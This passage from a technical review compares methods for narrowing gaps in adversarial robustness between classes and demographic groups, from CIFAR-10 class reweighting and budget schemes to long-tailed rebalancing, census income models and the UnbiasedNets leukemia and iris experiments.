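These per-class results come from the fast gradient sign method, a weak, single-step attack. Under projected gradient descent with the same budget, the variance also grew, but the ResNet50 trained at 4/255 had an average accuracy of only 3.3%. At that average, accuracy could barely differ between classes, so some growth in variance was inevitable once the average rose.

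### Spread or closeness to other classes

The theory shows that greater spread can make a class less robust, but not that this is why cats are less robust. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that closeness to other classes matters more. They trained one network to distinguish cats from four other kinds of animal and another to distinguish cats from four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first task and the highest in the second. Both tasks used the same cat photographs, so neither group size nor spread in the photographs can explain the reversal.

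They also compared each class's robust accuracy with its spread and its average distance to the other classes, both measured in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy rose with distance and had no apparent relation to spread. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with cats because it covers only ten classes. Also, a network that confuses cats with dogs will probably represent them as similar, so the measured distance may partly result from the confusion.

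Other results support the role of closeness. Attacks mostly made Tian and colleagues' models mistake animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, removed automobiles, frogs, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10 before training. The worst class's robust accuracy barely changed, at 19.5% compared with 18.8% with all ten classes. Removing birds, cats, deer and dogs instead raised it to 50.7%, but mostly because the four weakest classes no longer counted towards the score. The weakest of the remaining six already had 48.5% in Xu and colleagues' ten-class model, so the increase is little evidence of how the removed classes affect the others.

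Lee and colleagues proved that a difference in spread matters less when the classes are farther apart. If the two centers in the earlier example were six units apart instead of four, error rates under attack after adversarial training with a budget of 1 would be 4.8% for the narrow class and 12.1% for the wide one. The gap would be 7 points instead of 24, with the same spreads and attacker.

### More weight compared with a larger margin

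Since the classes are already the same size, a remedy has to change something other than class size. Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), divides a class's robust error into ordinary error and boundary error. Ordinary error is the share of images that the model gets wrong before any attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but wrong under one.

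FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and regularly measures both errors on 300 held-out images per class. If either error exceeds the average by more than a set limit, such as 5 points, the method makes an adjustment in one of two ways. Reweighting makes that class's errors count more in the loss. The alternative, which Xu and colleagues call remargin, trains the class against a larger perturbation budget, up to 16/255. The combined version does both. With a limit of 5 points, the results for the ResNet18 were:

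| Training | Lowest clean accuracy of any class | Highest boundary error of any class | Lowest robust accuracy of any class | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 66.2% | 55.9% | 17.3% | 43.6% |
| Reweighting | 77.5% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 42.4% |
| Larger margins | 75.1% | 50.6% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Both | 73.2% | 44.5% | 30.5% | 47.3% |

Reweighting raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 9.4 points, slightly more than larger margins did, but it barely reduced the highest boundary error. The improvement came mostly from classifying more images correctly, not from making correctly classified images harder to attack. Reweighting was much less effective in a larger network, a WRN28, where it raised the worst class's robust accuracy by only 2 points, from 21.2% to 23.2%. Larger margins raised it by 8.3 points, and the two methods together raised it by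 11.7.

Xu and colleagues examined the difference by adjusting the training of one class, deer. Multiplying the weight on its boundary error by up to 4.5 reduced that error but raised ordinary error, whereas multiplying its training budget by up to 2.5 reduced boundary error without raising ordinary error. A likely reason is that their boundary loss rewards the network for giving the same output before and after an attack, whether or not that output is correct. A network that always classifies a certain deer as a horse has no boundary error on that image. Extra weight on this loss therefore reduces the relative penalty for consistent mistakes.

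Weighting a class more heavily has nearly the same effect on training as adding copies of its images, so these results also indicate what duplicating examples can achieve. In the example with two bell curves, counting every wide-class input twice gives both classes an error of 25.2% under attack. The wide class's error falls by 10 points, but the narrow class's rises by 14, because the weight can only move the boundary from one class toward the other. A neural network's boundary can also bend, so a class can gain margin in one place without an equal loss elsewhere. However, extra weight alone doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a boundary.

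The combined version of FRL lowered the ResNet18's average clean accuracy from 84.5% to 83.0%. It raised that model's average robust accuracy, partly because it trained some classes against a stronger attacker, but lowered the WRN28's by 1 point. Sun and colleagues had less success when they reran the method. The worst class's robust accuracy was 19.4% with a limit of 5 points and 23.8% with a limit of 7 points, compared with 18.8% for adversarial training alone.

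### Choosing a different attack for each class

Later methods disagree about whether a weak class should face a stronger or a weaker attack during training. Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA) makes the attack weaker. It sets the budget for class k to

ε_k = (λ + r_k) × ε

where ε is the standard budget, r_k is the class's current robust accuracy and λ is a constant. If λ were 0.5, a class with 70% robust accuracy would train at 1.2 times the standard budget and one with 20% at 0.7 times. Unlike FRL, CFA trains a network from the start, and it also adjusts how strongly the loss penalizes changes under attack, as *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) explains.

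In Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), Sun and colleagues also use weaker attacks on vulnerable classes. They stop each attack when the network's prediction changes, then train on the last version of the image that the network classified correctly and the first it misclassified. They reasoned that a full-strength attack pushes an image from a vulnerable class so far past the boundary that the network cannot learn from it without losing accuracy. A second term in the loss discourages attacks from making the network assign most images to the same few classes.

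Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, changed the attack's direction as well as its size. An ordinary attack pushes an image across the nearest boundary, so it rarely pushes anything toward a distinctive class such as automobile. They instead gave each training attack a target class, favoring the classes that the network most often predicts by mistake, such as cat. This trained the network to resist those mistakes. They kept CFA's rule for setting budgets.

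Medi, Jung and Keuper's next method, *TRIX* (2025), trains strong classes against a weaker attack aimed at a random target class, and weak classes against the usual attack, which can end in any wrong class. Later in training, it also gives weak classes more weight and larger budgets, reversing CFA's rule. When the network confuses two classes, TRIX moves weight from the stronger to the weaker, so the cat class takes weight mainly from similar animals rather than from automobiles. This idea comes from DAFA, in which Lee and colleagues argue that moving a weak class's boundary with a close neighbor helps that class and lowers average accuracy less than moving a distant boundary would.

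The 2025 study compared these methods on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. It tested them with AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255. All the methods built on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the model's outputs. One of them, WAT, reweights the classes to focus on the one with the worst results.

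| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst class's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 82.2% | 49.7% | 23.1% |
| FRL | 82.9% | 45.3% | 26.7% |
| BAT | 86.9% | 46.0% | 18.5% |
| WAT | 80.0% | 46.2% | 28.8% |
| CFA | 79.7% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| FAIR-TAT | 79.5% | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| DAFA | 81.9% | 49.5% | 30.2% |
| TRIX | 82.7% | 49.1% | 32.7% |

TRIX raised the worst class's robust accuracy by about 9.5 points and lowered the average by 0.7 points. WAT raised the worst class by 5.7 points but lowered the average by 3.6. CFA and FAIR-TAT did not lower average robust accuracy, but they reduced clean accuracy by more than 2 points. The developers of two of the methods reported these figures. They may have tuned their own methods more carefully, although they used the official code for the others.

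In the AutoAttack comparison, BAT had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest worst-class robust accuracy, below even that of training with no adjustment. One would expect this result if weaker training attacks had simply traded robustness for accuracy on unaltered images. Sun and colleagues had reported that BAT raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 18.8% to 29.7% and average robust accuracy from 47.1% to 55.5%, but they compared it with basic adversarial training and measured those figures with an attack weaker than AutoAttack.

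FAIR-TAT's advantage also depends on the training method it is added to. In the 2024 study, which used projected gradient descent, adding it to basic adversarial training raised the worst class's robust accuracy only from 19.6% to 19.7% and lowered the average from 47.9% to 46.7%. Adding it to TRADES raised the worst class from 24.3% to 26.2% and lowered the average from 53.1% to 51.9%. In the same study, class-specific attacks account for only part of CFA's gains. CFA raised the worst class from 19.6% to 22.8%, but averaging the network's settings over training, which treats all classes alike, raised it to 21.3%.

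Medi and colleagues added the components of TRIX one at a time to measure their effects, again using projected gradient descent. TRADES alone had a worst-class robust accuracy of 26.8%. Mixing the two kinds of attack raised it to 28.2%, adding class-specific budgets raised it to 30.7%, and adding class weights raised it to 38.9%. The weights made the largest difference, which qualifies Xu and colleagues' finding that reweighting does little for robustness. Weights appear to work better with class-specific budgets, and when they shift the boundary between similar classes. The order of addition may also matter, since the study did not test the weights on their own.

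### What the remedies act on

These methods act on the margin by changing where training places the boundary. They don't change the number of images, their labels or how much they vary. DAFA and TRIX use confusion between classes to guide how they separate them, but they cannot make a photograph of a cat look less like one of a dog. Even with TRIX, the weakest CIFAR-10 class remained 16 points below average. On CIFAR-100, which also has equal class sizes, the worst class's robust accuracy rose only from 1.5% to 2.9%, while the average was about 25%.

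Applying the same remedies to demographic groups is harder, because their members usually belong on both sides of the boundary. In the earlier loan example, if the same boundary were best for women and men, giving women extra weight would not move it, however close to it they were. Larger training budgets for women could widen their margin on both sides, but only if the women on one side are far enough from those on the other.

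## Unequal group sizes: what imbalance causes and what rebalancing repairs

A group with few training examples can become less robust for two reasons. Training minimizes the model's total error, and mistakes on a small group add little to that total. The model also has fewer examples of the group to learn from. Giving those examples more weight corrects the first problem but not the second, because it adds no new information about the group. The classes of CIFAR-10 differ in robustness even though they are the same size, so one has to judge rebalancing against the gaps that exist without imbalance.

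### How imbalance moves the boundary

In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of each class's share of the data. Their model has unlimited data, so neither class lacks examples, but one class is R times as common as the other. The two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread.

Let the centers of the clouds lie D standard deviations apart. On the line that joins them, the boundary with the fewest errors lies at a distance

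t = log R / D

from the midpoint, on the side of the rare class. As with classes of unequal spread, an attack of ε standard deviations has the same effect as moving each center ε closer to the midpoint, so the best robust boundary lies at

t = log R / (D − 2ε)

which is farther into the rare class's territory. With D = 4 and R = 10, training against a budget of 1 doubles the shift from 0.58 to 1.15. The resulting error rates are:

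| Training | Clean error, common class | Clean error, rare class | Error under attack, common class | Error under attack, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 33.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.1% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 56.0% |
| Either, with equal class weights | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Adversarial training reduces the overall error under attack from 8.3% to 6.5% by making the rare class much easier to attack. This lowers the overall error because common inputs outnumber rare ones ten to one. Weighting the classes equally puts the boundary back at the midpoint and removes the gap between them, but it raises the overall error under attack to 15.9%.

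With many features, the quantity that shrinks from D to D − 2ε becomes the length, or norm, of a vector, so Hu and colleagues call this effect a change of norm. They proved that it widens the gap in clean accuracy whenever R is above 1. It widens the gap more as R increases, as long as neither class has an error rate above 50%. They also showed that finding the robust classifier is equivalent to linear regression with a penalty on large weights that grows with the attack budget.

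A change of direction is a separate effect that lowers accuracy on both classes even when they are the same size. It arises because robust training has to ignore weak features, as in Xu and colleagues' model. Hu and colleagues gave an example with four strong features and 48 weak ones. An ordinary classifier uses all of them and has a clean error below 0.01% on both classes. A robust classifier uses only the four strong ones, and if the classes are equally common, its error rises to 2.3% on both. If one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, the change of norm raises the rare class's error to 50%, while the common class's error falls back below 0.01%.

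Hu and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, but the same example gives error rates under attack. The robust classifier's error is 30.9% on both classes when they are equal in size, but with the imbalance it is 93.3% on the rare class and 0.6% on the common one.

### Heavy tails

These results depend on how quickly each class's density falls with distance from its center. With Gaussian distributions, an input far enough on the rare class's side is more likely to belong to that class, however large R is. Cauchy distributions have much heavier tails, and the two classes have almost the same density far from both centers. If R is large enough compared with the distance between the centers, the best classifier therefore assigns every input to the common class. Accuracy is then 100% for the common class and 0% for the rare class with or without robust training, so robust training cannot widen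 the gap.

Hu and colleagues also proved that robust training narrows the gap for Cauchy data when the classes are far enough apart. The single-feature case shows why. The best boundary then lies at a roughly fixed fraction of the way from the midpoint to the rare class's center, about a third when R = 4. An attack brings the centers closer together, so this fraction corresponds to a shorter distance and the boundary moves back towards the midpoint, whereas for Gaussian data it moves further away.

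Hu and colleagues tested the theory with imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic data and MNIST, and a small two-layer network on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy on all three datasets whenever the classes were unequal. The widening grew with the imbalance ratio on the synthetic data and MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it fell almost to zero at ratios of 5 and 10.

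At those ratios, even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified nearly every image from the rare class. Hu and colleagues compared this with the Cauchy case and found that CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than MNIST digits. Further experiments ruled out a shortage of data or a small network as the explanation. The result is still weak evidence for heavy tails, because a class with almost no accuracy cannot lose much more, whatever the cause.

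Hu and colleagues also reported an error in a proof by Ma and colleagues, whose theory links the training budget to the variance of robust accuracy between classes. One step relies on an inequality that fails for small budgets. The increase in variance that Ma and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 does not depend on the proof.

### When the rare group is a combination

Some groups are small only because their two attributes rarely occur together. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. A model can learn to classify the birds by background, and will then misclassify land birds in front of water and water birds in front of land. Researchers call such a shortcut a spurious correlation.

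Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyzed a simplified version of this problem. Each input has a core feature that always agrees with the label, such as the bird's shape, and a spurious feature that agrees with it in a share ζ of the training data. The values of both features follow bell curves. Let m₁ and m₂ be the separability of the core and spurious features, measured as the squared distance of each cluster's center from the midpoint in standard deviations. The accuracy of the best linear classifier on a subgroup is then

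Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

with a plus sign if the spurious feature agrees with the label and a minus sign if it does not. Here τ measures how heavily the classifier relies on the spurious feature, and it increases with ζ.

Adversarial training is hard to analyze because the attack changes as the model changes. Wang, Pan and Wang therefore trained one classifier, attacked the training data once, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. The table applies this procedure to four cases with one number per feature and an L-infinity budget of 0.3 standard deviations. In the second and third columns, 1 and 2 are distances from the midpoint in standard deviations. All accuracies are on unaltered inputs.

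| Share with matching background | Shape | Background | Matching birds, before | Mismatched birds, before | Matching birds, after | Mismatched birds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 88.3% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 82.1% |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 91.9% | 57.7% | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 98.7% | 8.4% |

With the same 95% skew, accuracy on mismatched birds before any attack ranges from 28.0% to 94.1%, depending on which feature is easier to separate. Training on attacked data then raises the rare subgroup's accuracy in two cases and lowers it in the other two. This is probably because an L-infinity attack weakens both features by the same amount, so the feature with the weaker signal loses a larger share of it. At 70% agreement, the background predicts the label only weakly on average, and the second classifier relies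 on it less. At 95%, the outcome depends mainly on whether shape or background is easier to separate.

Wang, Pan and Wang reached the same conclusion about L-infinity attacks but found no consistent improvement under L2 attacks. Standard adversarial training and their two-stage procedure gave similar patterns. They used only synthetic data because separability is hard to measure or control in real images. They did not report each subgroup's accuracy under attack.

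In this model, half the birds are land birds and half the backgrounds are land, so each attribute is balanced, but their combinations are not. Giving all four combinations equal shares makes the best classifier ignore the background, and every subgroup then has 84.1% accuracy in the first two cases. In the second case, this raises accuracy by 26 points for mismatched birds and lowers it by 8 points for matching birds.

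### Rebalancing in adversarial training

Real datasets are often long-tailed, meaning that a few classes contain most of the examples. To study this, researchers usually discard images from CIFAR-10 so that each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. At an imbalance ratio of 10, class sizes run from 5,000 airplanes to 500 trucks. The first study of adversarial training on such data, *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), found that both clean and robust accuracy fell from common to rare classes. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy more for the rare classes.

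Resampling draws images from rare classes more often. If airplanes outnumbered trucks ten to one, each truck image would appear ten times as often as each airplane image. Adversarial training alters the truck image differently each time, but every version stays within the perturbation budget around one of the same few photographs. Reweighting instead gives each image from a rare class a larger weight in the loss. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, 2021) found that large weights on rare classes drastically reduced performance on common ones, and attributed this to poor separation between the classes.

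The most common correction is balanced softmax. A classifier gives each class a score z and turns the scores into probabilities. If class i has nᵢ training images, balanced softmax trains the model on the adjusted probability

n_y × exp(z_y) / Σ nᵢ × exp(zᵢ)

where y is the correct class. An airplane starts with ten times the head start of a truck, so during training the truck's score must be higher by log 10, or 2.3, to make the two equally likely. The classifier drops the factors nᵢ when it is used, and trucks keep the higher scores. In the model with two bell curves, this adjustment exactly cancels the shift caused by R.

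*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) identified balanced softmax as a critical component of RoBal, the method from the 2021 study. The simpler combination of adversarial training and balanced softmax is called AT-BSL.

Imbalance also affects the attacks used in training. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) found that attacks on a model trained with long-tailed data mostly push images into the common classes, so the model trains on few attacked images that resemble rare classes. Their method, REAT, counts how many attacked images the model assigned to each class during the previous pass through the data, then adjusts the attack's objective to spread them more evenly. Combined with other corrections for long-tailed data, this led the model to assign five times as many attacked images to rare classes.

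Li and colleagues also found that part of RoBal's apparent robustness came from its final layer, which made gradients too small for standard attacks to use. Multiplying the model's scores by a constant made these attacks effective again.

### How much equal weights recover

*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports robust accuracy for each of the five rarest classes at an imbalance ratio of 10. Its method begins with 40 passes of ordinary training, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that averages the classes equally and penalizes differences between them. The method gives extra weight to classes with high losses, not just those with few images, because a class such as cat can be weak without being rare.

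The table compares the results of Wang, Guo and colleagues with those of Xu and colleagues for the full, balanced CIFAR-10. Both studies attacked a ResNet18 with projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255. The averages for the five most common classes are calculated from the overall averages that Wang, Guo and colleagues reported.

| Class | Images in long-tailed set | Balanced data | Long-tailed, adversarial training | Long-tailed, AT-BSL | Long-tailed, TAET |
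|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,391 | 33.6% | 14.7% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Frog | 1,077 | 48.5% | 17.7% | 27.0% | 34.8% |
| Horse | 834 | 53.0% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 32.5% |
| Ship | 645 | 59.2% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 36.3% |
| Truck | 500 | 57.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% |
| Average of five rarest | | 50.4% | 15.7% | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| Average of five most common | | 39.0% | 35.6% | 31.2% | 39.4% |

Ships and trucks are among the most robust classes when every class has 5,000 images, so their low accuracy on long-tailed data is good evidence that group size matters. The five classes that are rare in the long-tailed data lead the other five by 11 points when the data is balanced, but trail by 20 under plain adversarial training on the long-tailed data. Balanced softmax reduces that deficit to 9 points, which reverses about a third of the 31-point change. Of the 11 points recovered, 4 come from lower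 robustness in the common classes.

Some of the remaining loss probably comes from scarcity. The long-tailed set has about 20,400 images, compared with 50,000 in the full one, and reweighting cannot replace the missing images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* supports this explanation. It reports that data augmentation, which creates varied versions of each image, substantially improved robustness, and it attributes the gain to more diverse examples, based on further experiments. Balanced softmax was also prone to overfitting. In tests by Wang, Guo and colleagues, its robustness peaked around the 25th pass through the data, then declined while clean accuracy kept rising.

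TAET's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The test set was also long-tailed, with only about 100 trucks, so the truck figures could easily be off by several points. Under the stronger AutoAttack, average robust accuracy was 30.6% for TAET and 25.3% for AT-BSL, a smaller lead than under projected gradient descent. On DermaMNIST, a naturally long-tailed set of 10,015 skin lesion images in seven diagnostic categories, the AutoAttack averages were 21.7% for TAET and 21.0% for AT-BSL.

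### Larger perturbations for rare classes

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, used the size of the training attack as a second way to correct imbalance. A stronger attack on a class pushes its training images closer to the boundary, and the boundary moves away in response. Their method, RobustLT, gives class y the budget

ε_y = (1 − α) × ε + α × ε × √(log K_y) / A

where ε is the standard budget, K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and A is the average of √(log K) over all training images. Dividing by A keeps the average budget at ε. With α = 0.3 and an imbalance ratio of 10, airplanes train at about 5.6/255 and trucks at about 11/255. The method also starts with no perturbation and increases it gradually, so that the attacked data do not change too abruptly early in training.

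Zhang and colleagues proved that suitable budgets can equalize two classes of equal spread, but only if the classes are far enough apart for the degree of imbalance. In the earlier example with D = 4, the budgets would have to satisfy

(2 − ε_common)² − (2 − ε_rare)² = 2 log R

When R = 4, budgets of 0.2 and about 1.3 are enough to close the gap. When R = 10, budgets alone cannot close it, because the right-hand side is 4.6 and the left-hand side cannot exceed 4. Equal class weights close the gap at any ratio.

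RobustLT can be added to methods that already correct for class size. Zhang and colleagues tested these combinations on a large network, using projected gradient descent at 8/255. They reported robust accuracy for all ten classes and for the eight rarest, so the figures for the two most common classes can be calculated.

| Imbalance ratio | Base method | Two most common, before | Eight rarest, before | Two most common, with RobustLT | Eight rarest, with RobustLT |
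|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adversarial training | 77.6% | 24.5% | 73.2% | 28.1% |
| 10 | TAET | 61.7% | 37.6% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| 10 | AT-BSL | 72.7% | 39.9% | 66.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | Adversarial training | 82.4% | 10.9% | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| 100 | TAET | 57.8% | 20.3% | 55.0% | 24.5% |
| 100 | AT-BSL | 69.1% | 26.4% | 67.1% | 32.3% |

RobustLT improved robustness in the rare classes in every row and reduced it in the common ones. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the gap between common and rare classes was 53 points with plain adversarial training, 33 with AT-BSL and 22 with both AT-BSL and RobustLT. The two most common classes are airplanes and automobiles, which led the other eight by about 20 points in Xu and colleagues' balanced data. The gap that remains with both corrections is therefore close to the one that exists without imbalance. At a ratio of 100, the best combination still leaves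 a gap of 35 points.

AT-BSL in this comparison also included data augmentation, so class weights account for only part of its improvement. Augmentation may also explain why AT-BSL was more robust than TAET here, the opposite of what Wang, Guo and colleagues found. In the average over eight classes, a gain for cats could also hide a continuing loss for trucks.

RobustLT's gains persisted under AutoAttack. At an imbalance ratio of 50, it raised AT-BSL's average robust accuracy from 34.6% to 37.5%. The gains were smaller in a ResNet18 than in the large network.

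Methods designed for balanced data also helped. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, AT-BSL alone had 18.8% robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes. Adding CFA raised this to 21.4%, DAFA to 22.1% and RobustLT to 23.3%. CFA gives the weakest classes smaller budgets, so larger budgets are not the only way to help rare classes.

### Race, sex and age

No published experiment appears to have equalized race, sex or age in the training data and then measured robust accuracy for each group. The skin diagnosis study *CAMEO* came close but did not separate its results by skin tone. It is therefore unknown whether demographic rebalancing closes robustness gaps.

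Face recognition models can be less accurate for some groups even when the training groups are equal in size and there is no attack. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) tested models trained on BUPT-Balancedface, which contains the same number of people from each of four racial groups. All of them were more accurate on white faces than on the other three groups. Training on white faces also improved accuracy for other groups, so a group's accuracy depends on more than its own share of the data.

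*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) varied the racial mix while keeping the number of people constant. Accuracy was most equal across the four groups when the training data included only two of them, in proportions of 25% and 75%. A very unequal training mix can therefore give the most equal accuracy, though these results don't cover accuracy under attack.

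*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) found smaller robustness gaps where the data were more balanced, but it examined changes to training data, not inputs. It calculated how often predictions for Black and white people would stay the same if some training data were biased. The racial gap was minimal in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, whose data were more balanced, and large in Wisconsin and Oregon, where Black people were severely underrepresented. The states may differ in other ways, and the study called for further work to establish a connection.

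### Attacks on men and women in census data

Rivas and Frank measured accuracy under attack separately for men and women but did not rebalance the data. Some of their models had the limit described earlier on the difference between the sexes in predicted high incomes, which in their census data means more than $50,000 a year.

On a linear model trained in the ordinary way, Rivas and Frank's strongest attack overturned 18.9% of correct predictions for men and 6.3% for women. The groups behind this threefold difference also differ in income, since the reported rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes. The comparison between men and women changes when high and low earners are separated, as the table of accuracy before and after the attack shows. The figures for low earners are derived from the average of the two income classes, which Rivas and Frank reported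 for each sex.

| Training | High-earning men | High-earning women | Low-earning men | Low-earning women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.6% → 49.2% | 49.4% → 35.2% | 90.0% → 73.4% | 98.2% → 93.4% |
| Adversarial | 57.6% → 54.9% | 40.2% → 38.9% | 90.1% → 87.4% | 98.0% → 97.5% |
| Adversarial, with limit | 41.8% → 39.5% | 44.8% → 42.3% | 95.1% → 93.4% | 97.5% → 96.7% |

With ordinary training, the attack reduced accuracy by 14 points for high-earning women and 12 points for high-earning men. Women had an overall advantage because the model classified low-earning women correctly far more often than low-earning men, even under attack. High-earning women had the lowest accuracy of the four subgroups both before and after the attack.

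Adversarial training made all four subgroups much harder to attack but reduced clean accuracy by 9 points on high-earning women and 4 points on high-earning men. Adding the limit raised accuracy on high-earning women to 44.8% but lowered it on high-earning men from 57.6% to 41.8%, so a 17-point gap in men's favor became a 3-point gap in women's. Rivas and Frank proved that equal rates of predicting a high income place no restriction on this gap, so a model can satisfy the limit perfectly and still recognize high earners of one sex far more often than those of the other.

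Duplicating women's records until the sexes had equal numbers would still leave high earners at 11% of the women. Balancing the combinations would require adding high-earning women specifically, as with the mismatched birds. Rivas and Frank did not try this, so their results cannot show whether it would make high-earning women harder to attack. They also averaged only three runs, and accuracy on high-earning women varied by about 4 points between runs, so the difference between losses of 12 and 14 points may be due to chance.

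## Leukemia and iris data: equal counts compared with equal density

Rebalancing usually means giving every class the same number of examples or the same total weight. In *UnbiasedNets*, Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues (2023) argued that a dataset is instead balanced when its classes have equal density, meaning about the same average number of examples per unit of volume in the part of the input space that each class occupies. A class whose examples vary widely would then need more examples than a compact class. They tested the idea on two types of leukemia and three species of iris, so their groups are output classes, not demographic groups.

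### Leukemia after equalizing the counts

The leukemia data consist of genetic measurements from patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) or acute myeloid leukemia (AML). The training set has 27 patients with ALL and 11 with AML, and the test set has 20 with ALL and 14 with AML. Naseer and colleagues selected the five most informative measurements and trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units.

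*UnbiasedNets* then changed the inputs by between 1% and 40% of their values. It searched for changes that caused errors using model checking, a formal method that, if it finishes in time, either finds a failure within a given limit or proves that there is none. The paper calls these changes noise, but it searched for harmful ones, as an attack does. *FANNet* (2019), an earlier study of a leukemia network, had used model checking to show that the network tolerated changes of up to 11%. It had also found that the training data was biased.

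When its inputs were altered, the network misclassified AML patients more readily than ALL patients. Naseer and colleagues then removed randomly chosen ALL patients from the data until the two classes were the same size, and repeated this with different random choices. AML patients were still easier to misclassify. The bias did not appear on unaltered inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed it.

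As with CIFAR-10, equal counts did not produce equal robustness, but this does not show that density caused the difference. The attack could change each measurement by up to a set percentage of its value, so larger values could change by larger absolute amounts. If AML patients had higher readings on the selected genes, the attack on their data was stronger.

### How the method works

To measure the gap, Naseer and colleagues divided the number of misclassified inputs in each class i by the number of correctly classified ones. They called this ratio R_i and defined robustness bias as

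B_R = the largest value, over all classes i, of | R_i − average R of the other classes |

B_R is zero if all classes fail equally often. Otherwise it depends on the overall failure rate as well as the gap between classes. If 10% of one class and 30% of another fail, B_R is 0.32. If 40% and 60% fail, the gap is still 20 points but B_R is 0.83. A method could therefore lower B_R by making both classes more robust, without narrowing the gap in robust accuracy.

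The method first finds the largest change at which the network makes no errors. It then applies larger changes and counts the errors in each class. The class with the most errors receives the most synthetic examples.

To create these examples, the method finds the lowest and highest values of each feature within a class and widens this range by the tolerated change. If the ranges of two classes overlap, it removes the overlap, so that ranges of 2 to 8 and 7 to 10, for example, become 2 to 7 and 8 to 10. The method narrows the ranges further for features whose values cluster tightly, then draws random values from the resulting ranges.

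Next, the method removes near-duplicates by grouping similar examples within each class and keeping one from each group. Finally, it checks whether the correlations between features resemble those in the original data, and generates new examples if they do not.

The synthetic examples avoid the values that both classes share, so they make the classes appear more separate as well as changing their density. This makes the result harder to interpret, because any improvement could come from either change.

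### Results on leukemia and iris

Naseer and colleagues compared their method with four common ways of equalizing class counts. Random undersampling deletes examples from larger classes, and random oversampling copies examples from smaller ones. SMOTE creates new examples between neighboring examples in a small class. ADASYN does the same but creates more of them where the small class is hardest to tell from the others.

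The iris data contain four measurements of each flower and the same number of flowers from each of the three species. The researchers used 120 flowers for training and 30 for testing. The table gives the average and standard deviation of B_R over ten runs, except for the original data, which have a single value.

| Training data | Leukemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.223 | 0.473 |
| Random undersampling | 0.171 ± 0.07 | 0.504 ± 0.11 |
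| Random oversampling | 0.221 ± 0.07 | 0.806 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE | 0.145 ± 0.08 | 0.771 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN | 0.243 ± 0.06 | not suited to the data |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.124 ± 0.05 | 0.491 ± 0.15 |

UnbiasedNets had the lowest average on leukemia, but its lead over SMOTE was only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance given ten runs and standard deviations of this size. Its lead over random oversampling and ADASYN was about 0.1, which is more convincing.

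Even so, the runs all used the same few patients, so they show how much the results vary with training and resampling, but not how much they would vary with different patients. If two of the 14 AML patients in the test set fail at some noise level, one more failure would raise that class's ratio from 0.17 to 0.27. That increase is as large as the whole improvement from 0.223 to 0.124.

No method reduced the average bias on iris, where the counts were already equal. Iris was the better test of the density idea, because equalizing counts could not have helped. Average bias was slightly higher with UnbiasedNets than with the original data, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

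The comparison on iris also favors UnbiasedNets. Random oversampling and SMOTE need classes of unequal size, so Naseer and colleagues first discarded half of the flowers at random to create an imbalance. Undersampling lost only a quarter of each class. They acknowledged that the deletions might partly explain the poor results of oversampling and SMOTE, but still suspected the added examples, because undersampling also loses data and did not increase the bias much. However, undersampling lost less data and kept the classes equal, so the comparison cannot show whether the deletions or the added examples caused the poor results.

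They also tested the two halves of their method separately on leukemia. Adding synthetic AML patients reduced the bias slightly more than the full method did, and removing similar ALL patients reduced it the most. Both changes bring the counts closer together, so these results cannot separate the effect of equal density from that of equal counts either.

### Nobody measured the density

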